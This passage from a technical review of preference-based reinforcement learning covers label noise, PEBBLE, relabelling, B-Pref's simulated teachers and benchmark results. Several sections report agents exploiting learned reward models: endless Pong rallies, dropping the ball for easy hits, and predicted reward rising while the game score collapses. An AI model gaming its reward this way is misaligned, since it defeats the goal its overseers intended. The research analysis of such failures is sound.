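Mistakes alone could account for a gap of this size. If a labeller flips a fraction $\varepsilon$ of two-way answers at random, each answer carries at most

$$1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of information instead of one. At the 5% to 10% mistake rates that Ibarz and colleagues observed in their own labellers, the loss is between 29% and 47%. That range includes the 40% from Atari, but the calculation is only a rough guide. People probably make most of their mistakes on pairs that are nearly equal, where a wrong answer does less harm.

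### Where people did better than the scripted teacher

In the Ant task, a four-legged robot should move to the right as fast as possible. Human labels clearly beat scripted ones here, probably because the contractors were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The ground-truth reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

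This result owes more to the labellers' instructions than to their judgement. Suppose one clip shows a fallen robot sliding quickly to the right and the other shows a standing robot that barely moves. The instructions required the contractor to choose the standing robot, while the scripted teacher would choose the sliding one if its speed outweighed the bonus for staying upright. If we measured label noise against the ground-truth reward, we would count the contractor's answer as an error, even though answers like it produced a better agent.

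In Enduro, the agent scores by passing other cars, but it rarely passes any by moving at random. The scripted teacher's labels were based only on this score, so they were little help. People tended to prefer clips in which the car made some progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn from their labels before it had passed any cars. With human labels, the agent did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score.

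The value of this help depended on the algorithm, because the human labelers in 2017 were making up for a weakness that another algorithm didn't have. In a comparison by Ibarz and colleagues, the 2017 agent scored 0 on Enduro with 5,500 scripted labels, while their own DQN agent scored about 1,600 with 6,800 scripted labels and no demonstrations.

Robots trained with 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better on the whole than robots trained on the ground-truth reward from which the labels came. The reward model may have learned to reward whatever usually comes before success. Christiano and colleagues also mention other possible explanations, such as a change in the relative scale of the rewards or the effect of the entropy bonus.

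Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer a more general explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They argue that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best the agent could have done from the same starting point. Suppose every step costs one point until the agent reaches a goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. The first has no regret, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Most people would prefer the first clip, but the 2017 formula predicts an even split.

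If people do judge clips by regret, a reward model fitted with the usual formula approximates the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each step's regret. An agent can learn quickly from this function because it scores every move immediately. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 small simulated tasks, and a standard algorithm learned faster from the fitted function than from the ground-truth reward. However, they generated the labels from the regret model itself, so the test supports the claim that agents can learn quickly from regret-based labels but doesn't show that the 2017 contractors judged by regret. Those contractors had instructions to consider only what happened in the clip, although they seem to have looked ahead anyway on Enduro.

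### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. They used scripted labels throughout, 700 on each robot task and 5,500 on each game, so human error could not affect the results.

Collecting all the labels at the start of training was particularly harmful, producing a reward model that captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model has to extrapolate to situations nobody has labelled. If it overestimates the reward there, the agent learns to seek those situations out. A labeller who saw the rallies could have corrected this by preferring clips in which the agent scored. Early labelling is therefore an extreme case of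 delay, because later behaviour is never labelled.

Clips were much more useful than single frames. On the robots, the agent would have needed many more comparisons to do equally well with segments only one step long. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so the best length depended on how long people took to judge them. Labellers needed some time to understand what they were looking at, and after that their time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clip at which labelling time was still roughly proportional to length. In early experiments, going below one or two seconds saved hardly any labelling time.

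In another test, the scripted teacher gave the true total reward of each segment instead of comparing segments, and the reward model learned to predict that total. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains more information than a choice between two segments. The totals were probably hard to fit because the rewards varied widely in size. On Atari, where the researchers reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

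### Adding demonstrations

Because a labeller can't reward behaviour that the agent never produces, Ibarz and colleagues gave the agent demonstrations, three to nine recorded episodes per game from an expert game tester. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then continued learning from a reward model while the recordings stayed in its replay buffer. In some runs the program also created labels without human input by pairing the agent's early clips with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstrations as better.

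Researchers combined demonstrations with human preference labels on nine Atari games, using between 1,133 and 6,800 labels. With about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat pure imitation on seven of the games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from labels alone. In Enduro, the agent did better without demonstrations because the expert played rather poorly.

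Most runs used a scripted teacher, but contractors also labelled two runs per game with demonstrations, one with the full number of labels and one with half. Human labels did better than scripted ones only on BeamRider. They did similarly on most games and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Much of the trouble came from the labellers' ideas of good play. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Labellers also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, probably to encourage exploration, but agents got stuck repeating pointless movements in the places the labellers had favoured.

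The labellers in Enduro had rewarded progress in much the same way but with the opposite result, perhaps because catching up with a car leads to passing it. In contrast, an agent can repeat easy hits or promising-looking movements indefinitely without getting any further.

Labels could also be vague without doing harm. On Q\*bert, a reward model trained on human labels couldn't distinguish covering one tile from covering two in a short clip, while one trained on scripted labels could. But over 1,000 steps, both models' rewards agreed well with the game score.

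Ibarz and colleagues measured the effect of plain mistakes by making the scripted teacher give wrong answers at various rates, using all 6,800 labels. Error rates of 5% to 10% made little difference on most games but substantially hurt performance on Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards in that game are so rare that most pairs of clips end in a tie, so a mistake spoils one of the few informative labels. The other games may have had more labels than they needed. In Pong, for example, agents mastered the game with very few scripted labels. The test covers only scattered mistakes, not shared habits like those in Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues also don't explain how they distinguished slips from deliberate disagreement with the score when they estimated the human error rate.

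### Reusing a finished reward model

A reward model that has trained one good agent may fail to train another. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best scripted run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better on any game than agents trained with fresh labels, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

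In a normal run, labellers see this kind of behaviour once it becomes common, and their answers correct the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. With fresh labels, they saw the score fall temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Delayed labels should therefore prolong these episodes, since the agent can keep exploiting an error until the reward model receives labels that correct it.

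McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the same failure on the Half-Cheetah robot. They used scripted labels and kept their number fixed, but varied the original agent's total training from one million to eight million steps. More training produced better original agents, yet their reward models were worse at teaching new ones. In the longest runs, most labelled segments showed good behaviour. The reward model had therefore seen little of the transition from bad to good that a beginner has to make. (More training didn't have a significant effect of this kind in their small grid worlds.)

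McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward model can't train a new agent, the method has learned a policy and not really a reward. That seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the 2017 scores. The scores are good evidence that people can steer an agent while it trains, but much weaker evidence that a few hundred or a few thousand labels are enough to define the task.

Developers then applied the approach to language models, and Knox and colleagues list InstructGPT, ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 among the systems fine-tuned with it.

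## 2021: how PEBBLE works

In its robot tasks, the 2017 method used a quarter of the labels on clips of an untrained policy. Its learning algorithms also discarded each batch of experience soon after collecting it. Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to avoid both kinds of waste.

PEBBLE lets the robot explore by itself before anyone labels anything. An untrained robot twitches and falls over, and two clips of this look much alike, so a person can hardly tell which is better. Even a correct answer is of limited use, because the clips cover few of the situations the robot will reach later. Ibarz and colleagues had dealt with this by adding demonstrations, but that requires someone who can provide them.

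PEBBLE also keeps old experience and updates its rewards whenever the reward model changes. It runs in this order:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without labels, earning a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. The program selects pairs of segments from the stored experience, and the teacher answers all of them.
3. The program fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
4. The new reward model recomputes the reward of every step in the replay buffer.
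5. The agent acts and learns from the buffer, using an off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC), until the next query session returns the program to step 2.

Researchers still build on this loop. *PRIMT* (2025) used it as the basis for all the methods compared, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) extended it to handle unreliable experts.

### Exploring before the first query

During exploration, the agent tries to maximise the entropy of the states it visits. State entropy is low if the agent keeps returning to a few postures and high if it spreads its visits evenly over many. SAC already has an entropy bonus, but it rewards varied actions, and a robot can apply very different torques from one moment to the next while only jittering on the spot. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) distinguishes between state entropy and action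 entropy.

An exact calculation of state entropy would require the probability of every state, which nobody can compute for a robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities. PEBBLE estimates it from distances instead. For each state $s_t$, the program finds the $k$-th nearest neighbour $s_t^k$ among the states visited so far and gives the agent the reward

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert.$$

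To see how this relates to entropy, suppose the agent has visited $n$ states, each described by $m$ numbers, and the $k$-th neighbour of state $i$ is at distance $d_i$. A ball of radius $d_i$ around the state then contains about $k$ of the $n$ states. Its volume is $c\,d_i^m$ for some constant $c$, so the density of visits there is roughly $k/(n c\,d_i^m)$. Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density:

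$$\hat H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{n c\,d_i^m}{k} = \frac{m}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log d_i + \text{constant}.$$

The estimate rises with the average log distance, so an agent that seeks out states with distant neighbours also spreads out its visits.

For example, suppose a robot has one joint, which has been at angles of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 radians, and $k$ is 2. The second-nearest neighbour of 0.1 is 0.1 away, so the reward there is $\ln 0.1 = -2.3$. The second-nearest neighbour of 2.0 is 1.8 away, so the reward there is $+0.6$, and the agent learns to move the joint to that angle. Once the joint has also been at 1.9 and 2.1, the reward at 2.0 drops to $-2.3$ as well. Visiting a region lowers the reward there, so the agent has to explore elsewhere.

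In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) had already used a reward of this kind to train agents before giving them a task. They reasoned that general exploration should reach any state that a later task might reward. Their agents learned from camera images, measured distances in a learned representation of those images and explored for 5 million steps on simulated robots. PEBBLE measures distances between the robot's states directly and explores for only 10,000 steps. That is too short to master any skill, but the exploration only has to make the robot's clips more varied.

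Varied clips can still be hard to judge, because the exploration reward is as high for an unfamiliar way of lying in a heap as for an unfamiliar way of standing. The reward also depends on the units of measurement, since a fast-changing velocity can contribute much more to the distance between states than a slow change of posture.

### The query session

In the experiments on simulated walking and running robots, each segment was 50 steps long and each session had 70 or 140 queries. PEBBLE stops training during a session, and the agent takes no steps until the teacher has answered the whole batch and the program has refitted the reward model.

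The pause hardly matters with a scripted teacher. But at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, 140 queries would pause training for a total of 7 to 12 minutes, and much longer if the labeller were away. PEBBLE avoids the problem of late answers because it does no training between a query and its answer. The clips can still be old, since the program may take them from anywhere in the stored experience.

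Lee and colleagues compared three ways to choose the pairs. Uniform sampling picks them at random. Disagreement sampling is the 2017 rule, which favours pairs on which the ensemble's predictions vary most. Entropy sampling draws a larger batch at random and keeps the pairs whose predicted outcome is least certain. If $\hat P$ is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first segment, the entropy in bits is

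$$H(\hat P) = -\hat P \log_2 \hat P - (1-\hat P)\log_2(1-\hat P).$$

The entropy of the predicted preference is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. Entropy sampling therefore favours pairs that the reward model scores almost equally, including pairs that really are equal. Unlike disagreement sampling, it needs only one network.

Entropy sampling has a disadvantage with human labellers that it doesn't have with an error-free scripted teacher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make the most mistakes when the two segments in a pair have nearly equal reward. As the reward model becomes more accurate, entropy sampling selects more of these pairs, so a human labeller would tend to make more mistakes.

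### Fitting the reward model, with no allowance for mistakes

PEBBLE trains its reward model with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and averages an ensemble of three networks. Each network's output passes through a tanh function, which keeps the reward for each step between −1 and 1. This bound stops the rewards from growing without limit when the teacher never makes mistakes, and keeps them at a size that suits SAC.

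PEBBLE's limit of −1 to 1 on each step's reward offers little protection against wrong labels. The total reward of a 50-step segment can be anywhere between −50 and 50, so the gap between two segments can approach 100, and a gap of 10 already makes the predicted preference nearly certain. PEBBLE also leaves out the 2017 assumption that 10% of answers are random. A wrong label on a pair with a gap of 10 therefore has its full effect on the rewards, about 1,200 times its effect under the 2017 loss. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts PEBBLE among the many methods that assume a perfect scripted teacher. This is accurate for PEBBLE's benchmark results, though its developers also labelled some clips themselves.

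In the appendix to *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tried adding a defence. They trained PEBBLE on a walking task with 500 queries, using a scripted teacher that made mistakes, and smoothed the labels by replacing 1 with 0.95 and 0 with 0.05. The gains were marginal. They present smoothing as following the 2017 method, but it's a different correction. The 2017 method adjusts the prediction, while smoothing adjusts the label. With smoothing, the slope of the loss for each step reward has size

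$$|\text{slope}| = |\hat P - 0.95|,$$

where $\hat P$ is the predicted probability of the answer the teacher gave. If that answer contradicts a gap of 10, $\hat P$ is almost zero and the slope is 0.95, so the mistake keeps 95% of its effect. Under the 2017 loss, the slope would be 0.0008. Smoothing also pulls correct labels on easy pairs back towards a gap of 2.9, even if the teacher never errs. The experiment is therefore no evidence against adding the 2017 correction to PEBBLE.

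### Why old experience needs new rewards

SAC trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. For each stored transition, consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, the critic learns to predict the target

$$y = r + \gamma\,\big[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\,\big].$$

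Here $a'$ is an action that the current policy $\pi$ would choose in $s'$. The term with $\alpha$ is SAC's bonus for varied actions. SAC then adjusts the actor to choose actions with a high $Q$ more often, while keeping its choices varied.

With this formula, SAC can learn from transitions that a much earlier policy produced. The effect of a robot applying certain torques in a certain posture does not depend on which policy chose them, and the current policy supplies $a'$. Only $r$ goes out of date, because an earlier reward model calculated it.

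Suppose the buffer contains three transitions that begin in the same standing posture. The robot lunges in the first, shuffles in the second and takes a proper step in the third. The early reward model scored the lunge highest, but after another query session the new reward model reverses the order. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all three actions have the same discounted future value of 5 points, and ignore the bonus for varied actions.

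| Action | Old reward | New reward | Value learned without relabelling | Value learned with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge | 0.8 | −0.5 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Shuffle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Step | −0.6 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 |

Without relabelling, the critic still ranks the lunge first, so SAC trains the actor to lunge even though the reward model now ranks it last. New experience corrects this only slowly. If the buffer holds 100 old lunges with a reward of 0.8 and each new lunge is stored with a reward of −0.5, the critic learns roughly the average. The robot must lunge 117 more times before that average falls below the shuffle's reward of 0.1.

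Without relabelling, the robot then starts to shuffle instead of stepping. The stored reward for the step is still −0.6, and the agent can correct it only by trying the step, which looks like a bad action. SAC varies its actions, so the agent will occasionally try it, but until then the robot keeps shuffling, which is the second-best action. With relabelling, the step has the highest value as soon as the critic has learned from the new rewards, and the robot doesn't have to take any new steps.

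In a full task the errors are larger, because the future value also depends on stored rewards. If every reward along a path is too high by 1.3, as it was for the lunge, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the estimated return is too high by up to $1.3/(1-0.99) = 130$.

Relabelling requires computing time but no new experience. It also makes the exploration phase more useful, because the program replaces the exploration rewards with the reward model's predictions. The agent can then learn the task from steps it took before the reward model existed.

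Kaufmann and colleagues credit relabelling to earlier work by Ibarz and colleagues as well as to PEBBLE. PEBBLE recalculates and stores all the rewards after each update of the reward model, whereas Ibarz and colleagues compute them afresh for every batch. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes relabelling as integral to PEBBLE because it stabilises learning while the reward model changes.

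Relabelling also means that a bad reward model in PEBBLE changes the rewards of all stored experience at once, including those for good behaviour from long before. In the 2017 method, a bad model affects the batches that the agent collects while that model is in use. PEBBLE's next update overwrites every reward again, which removes the error from the buffer if the reward model has been corrected. But the agent may have learned bad behaviour in the meantime.

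### What each part contributed on the Quadruped

Lee and colleagues tested the parts of PEBBLE on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot that must learn to walk, using error-free labels from a scripted teacher. The paper reports the results as learning curves, which show the direction of each effect more clearly than its exact size.

PEBBLE first tests SAC with only a reward model, then adds relabelling, then exploration. Relabelling improved performance considerably, as expected from the worked example. Exploration sped up learning and raised final performance. The paper suggests that more varied clips lead to a better reward model.

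This result supports exploration in general, but it doesn't test the argument that people can't judge random flailing, because a scripted teacher can rank two clips of a twitching robot from a tiny difference in reward. Exploration could have helped by giving the reward model more varied labels, filling the buffer with useful experience or giving the policy a better starting point, and the test doesn't separate these effects. The benefit could be larger for human labellers than the curves show, because clearer clips might also reduce mistakes, but the PEBBLE experiments didn't measure this.

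On Quadruped, disagreement and entropy sampling beat random selection, as they did in the later *B-Pref* tests. They gave no extra gain on the simpler Walker and Cheetah robots. This difference between tasks helps reconcile PEBBLE's result with the disappointing ones Ibarz and colleagues got from disagreement on Atari. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues also tried choosing queries whose segments covered as wide a range of states as possible. This did no better than random selection on Quadruped, and it slowed the program down. Variety and uncertainty are therefore not interchangeable as criteria for choosing queries, even though PEBBLE's exploration phase relies on variety.

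As in 2017, longer segments were much more useful than single steps, probably because 50 steps give the reward model more context. But the test counted labels, not the time a person would need to watch the clips.

### Behaviours that people taught

PEBBLE's developers also labelled clips themselves to teach behaviours that a standard reward does not describe well. The one-legged Hopper learned a backflip from 50 queries, and Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200. At the pace of the 2017 labellers, 50 answers would take about three or four minutes and 200 would take 10 to 17.

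The leg-waving experiment is the more informative of the two because the developers could teach the robot to wave either its left or its right front leg. If the movements had come mainly from the exploration phase, there would be no reason to expect the robot to use the leg the labeller wanted. In another experiment, the developers taught a pole on a cart to spin like a windmill, either clockwise or counter-clockwise.

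PEBBLE also used human labels to make up for a flaw in a benchmark's reward. The Walker robot has two legs, but an agent trained on the benchmark's reward learned to walk on one and still got the maximum score. With 200 human queries, PEBBLE trained the agent to walk on both legs in a more natural way. A scripted teacher could not have taught this preference, because it labels according to the benchmark's reward and would rate the one-legged walk as perfect.

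As with the new behaviours in Christiano et al. (2017), the evidence is a set of videos, and the labellers knew the method. A contractor unfamiliar with it might need more queries to teach the same behaviours.

PEBBLE used 50 queries for the backflip and Christiano and colleagues used 900, but the experiments don't show that PEBBLE needs 18 times fewer labels. The robots may have been different. Christiano and colleagues used the Hopper from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks, while PEBBLE's walking and running tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has its own version of the robot. Different people also decided what counted as a good flip, and no common score shows whether PEBBLE's flips were as reliable as those of 2017.

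The two methods also differ in several ways. Christiano and colleagues used the same settings for the backflip as for their other robot tasks, so about 225 of the 900 comparisons, more than four times PEBBLE's entire budget, showed an untrained policy. PEBBLE's robot had already explored before the first query and may well have been upside down by then, so the labellers could reward the beginnings of a flip from the start. The savings could therefore come partly from exploration, partly from SAC and partly from the choice of queries.

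Christiano and colleagues used 900 labels to train the backflip, but fewer might have been enough. They did not report trying it with 50 or 450.

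## 2021: PEBBLE and the 2017 method compared on robot benchmarks

Tasks with a ground-truth reward allow a fairer comparison than the backflips, because a scripted teacher can provide labels for both methods and both robots can be scored on the hidden reward. The PEBBLE paper and *B-Pref*, both from 2021, made this comparison. Lee, Smith and Abbeel worked on both papers, so PEBBLE's own developers ran both comparisons with the 2017 method.

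### Two families of tasks

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of tasks in which simulated bodies have to move. Both papers used the walking tasks for the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped, and the PEBBLE paper added a running task for Cheetah. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the maximum score is 1,000.

In Meta-World a robot arm handles objects on a table, in tasks such as pressing a button, opening a door or sweeping an object into a hole. The score is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the arm completes the task, so an arm that pushes the object to the edge of the hole and stops has failed. The scripted teacher instead compares segments by Meta-World's ordinary reward, which gives credit for partial progress at every step, so the teacher can rank two failures as easily as two successes. Lee and colleagues also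 varied the starting and goal positions between episodes, which makes the tasks harder than the standard fixed-position version.

*B-Pref* reports locomotion results as a ratio:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return when training on labels}}{\text{average return when training on the ground-truth reward}}.$$

A value of 1 means the labels were as useful to the agent as the real reward. The ratio can mislead when two methods use different learning algorithms. Suppose one algorithm scores 900 with the real reward and 810 with labels, while another scores 300 with either. The second has the better ratio, 1.0 against 0.9, even though its robot can barely walk.

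### A stand-in for the 2017 method

Neither paper ran the original code. Lee and colleagues wrote a new version using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm than the TRPO used in 2017. Like TRPO, PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, but its rule is simpler. Once an action has become, say, 20% more likely than it was before the update, making it even more likely does not improve the training objective. Later papers call this version PrefPPO.

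PrefPPO differs from the 2017 method in more than its learning algorithm. It uses PEBBLE's reward model, in which each network has three layers of 256 units, and like PEBBLE it does not assume that 10% of answers are random. Training pauses for each query session rather than running in parallel with labelling, and the sessions stay the same size instead of shrinking.

Using the same reward model for both methods makes this a cleaner test of their learning algorithms. But it shows less about how well the 2017 method handles wrong labels, because the version tested lacks the only part designed for them.

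### The PEBBLE paper's comparison

On the three locomotion tasks, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE 400, 700 or 1,400 labels and PrefPPO 1,400 or 2,100, with ten runs in each condition. On Walker and Cheetah, PEBBLE received its labels in ten sessions, 20,000 steps apart. Smaller budgets meant fewer queries per session, but the number of sessions stayed the same.

With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE reached the same performance as SAC trained on the ground-truth reward. PrefPPO did not match PPO trained on that reward, despite its larger budgets. These results are presented as learning curves without a table of scores, so "the same performance" is a judgement from the curves.

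On six Meta-World tasks, PEBBLE again matched SAC and beat PrefPPO on every one, with PrefPPO receiving at least comparable numbers of labels. The budgets were far larger here:

| Task | PEBBLE's label budgets | Human time for the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 | 8 to 14 hours |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 or 50,000 | 42 to 69 hours |

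These times assume that each answer takes three to five seconds, as it did for labellers in 2017. Meta-World segments were only ten steps long, so people might judge them faster or find them hard to judge. Either way, only a program could practically give 50,000 answers. In the PEBBLE paper's experiments with human trainers, nobody spent more than an hour labelling.

### Six simulated teachers

A teacher that never errs is a poor model of a person. For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues therefore wrote a scripted teacher with adjustable faults. For two segments of $H$ steps with ground-truth rewards $r$, it prefers segment $i$ to segment $j$ with probability

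$$P(\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^i_t\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^i_t\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^j_t\big)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with two additions. The factor $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment, from a coin toss at 0 to certainty as it goes to infinity. The factor $\gamma$ (unrelated to the agent's own discount factor) reduces the weight of the early part of a clip. After choosing, the teacher reverses its answer with probability $\varepsilon$. Oracle is the error-free version, and each of the other teachers changes one setting:

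| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher total | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0$ |
| Stoc | Picks at random with the probability above | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but reverses one answer in ten | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
| Skip | Declines if neither total reaches a threshold | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ |
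| Myopic | Counts later steps for more | $\gamma = 0.9$ |

(The appendix gives Mistake an error rate of 0. That would make it identical to Oracle and is presumably a misprint.)

The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the agent improves. Each is 10% of what an average segment earns under the current policy:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the policy's average return. If a robot scores 600 over 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment earns 30 and the threshold is 3. The Equal teacher then calls 31 against 29 a tie. The Myopic teacher is more extreme than its name suggests. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight.

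Mistake is wrong as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. It reverses 10% of its answers, which is equivalent to answering 20% at random, twice the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. Stoc is wrong mostly on close pairs, and its error rate depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change the labels from Oracle or Mistake, but Stoc would hardly ever be wrong. Performance losses under Stoc are therefore hard to compare across tasks.

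### Results with equal treatment

Lee and colleagues ran both methods with all six teachers on Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into. This time PrefPPO also explored before its first query, for 32,000 steps compared with PEBBLE's 10,000, and both methods chose queries by disagreement. Budgets went up to 2,000 labels for locomotion and 20,000 for manipulation. They tuned the settings separately for each task and compared scores at convergence, so slower learning wasn't penalised. They summarised ten runs by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores to limit the effect of a single lucky or failed run.

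PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most environments, by a wide margin on the manipulation tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct (Oracle, Skip and Equal) but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. The scores appear only in charts, so the best source of published numbers is a later re-run.

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple reran both methods with *B-Pref*'s code, ten times per condition, as baselines for their own reward model. Some of the experiments are older, as *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) already reports the same scores for 50 labels on Walker and Quadruped. The table shows ratios to training on the ground-truth reward, averaged over all of training, so a slow start lowers a score even if the robot does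 well in the end.

| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE: Oracle | PEBBLE: Mistake | PEBBLE: Stoc | PrefPPO: Oracle | PrefPPO: Mistake | PrefPPO: Stoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Cheetah, 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Quadruped, 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
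| Button Press, 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Sweep Into, 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

PEBBLE's scores are relative to SAC. The paper does not state clearly what PrefPPO's are relative to, but PPO is much more likely, since Metcalf and colleagues left PrefPPO out of their later experiments because it performed poorly. PPO had only 500,000 steps on Walker and had hardly learned to walk, so PrefPPO could score 1.0 by matching it and still walk poorly. The first row therefore doesn't show that PrefPPO walks better than PEBBLE, and only comparisons within one method are safe here.

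### What wrong labels cost

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues write only that existing methods often perform poorly when teachers give wrong labels. People often credit the paper with finding that 10% wrong labels reduce performance by 20%, but its text contains no such figure. Later papers about noise also cite it without giving the size of the loss. *RIME* (2024), which introduces a filter for wrong labels, cites it for a significant impairment at a 10% error rate, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* cites it for poor performance.

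In the re-run by Metcalf and colleagues, which covers 24 combinations of task and label budget, PEBBLE's total score was 18% lower with the Mistake teacher than with Oracle. So 20% is about right as an average, though it is attributed to the wrong source and is a poor guide to any particular task. The loss was 2% with 500 labels on Cheetah and 51% with 20,000 on Sweep Into. Standard deviations between runs in the table above range from 0.15 to 0.26 for PEBBLE, so the small losses could be chance, but the large ones on Quadruped and Sweep Into probably aren't.

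On two tasks, mistakes in the labels hurt performance about as much as halving the number of labels. On Walker, 1,000 labels with mistakes did about as well as 500 without (0.76 and 0.74). On Sweep Into, 20,000 with mistakes did about as well as 10,000 without (0.26 and 0.28). One would expect a loss of roughly this size, because randomly reversing 10% of two-way answers removes up to 47% of their information.

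Results on Quadruped were much worse. Training with 2,000 labels that included mistakes scored 0.55, about the same as training with 500 error-free labels (0.56). Increasing the number of labels from 50 to 2,000 raised the score from 0.38 to 0.94 when the labels were error-free, but only from 0.40 to 0.55 when they included mistakes. This result is a caution against relying on more labels to make up for careless labelling.

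Over the 16 combinations on the three locomotion tasks, labelling mistakes lowered PrefPPO's total by 3% and PEBBLE's by 14%. One possible reason is that relabelling applies a faulty reward model to all of PEBBLE's stored experience at once. Another is that PPO learned too little in the available steps for a worse reward model to affect its total. The second seems more likely, because wrong labels often did lower PrefPPO's scores in *B-Pref*, where the scores are from the end of training.

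The losses with the Stoc teacher are consistent with the point about units. On Button Press, PEBBLE lost none of its score with the Stoc teacher and a fifth of it with the Mistake teacher. On Quadruped, the two teachers lowered its score by about the same amount.

Since label smoothing had hardly helped, Lee and colleagues suggest other kinds of regularisation for later work.

### Ties can be better than correct answers

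On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than Oracle, although Oracle is never wrong. The re-run strengthens the result for Equal. PEBBLE did at least as well with Equal as with Oracle in 23 of the 24 combinations, and its total score was 14% higher with Equal.

The loss function may explain this. Suppose one clip earns 30.0 points and the other 30.1. Oracle correctly picks the second, and training then widens the predicted gap between them just as it would for clips that earn 10 and 30, so a correct label can make the reward model overestimate the difference. Labeling the pair a tie pulls the two predicted totals together, which is much closer to the truth.

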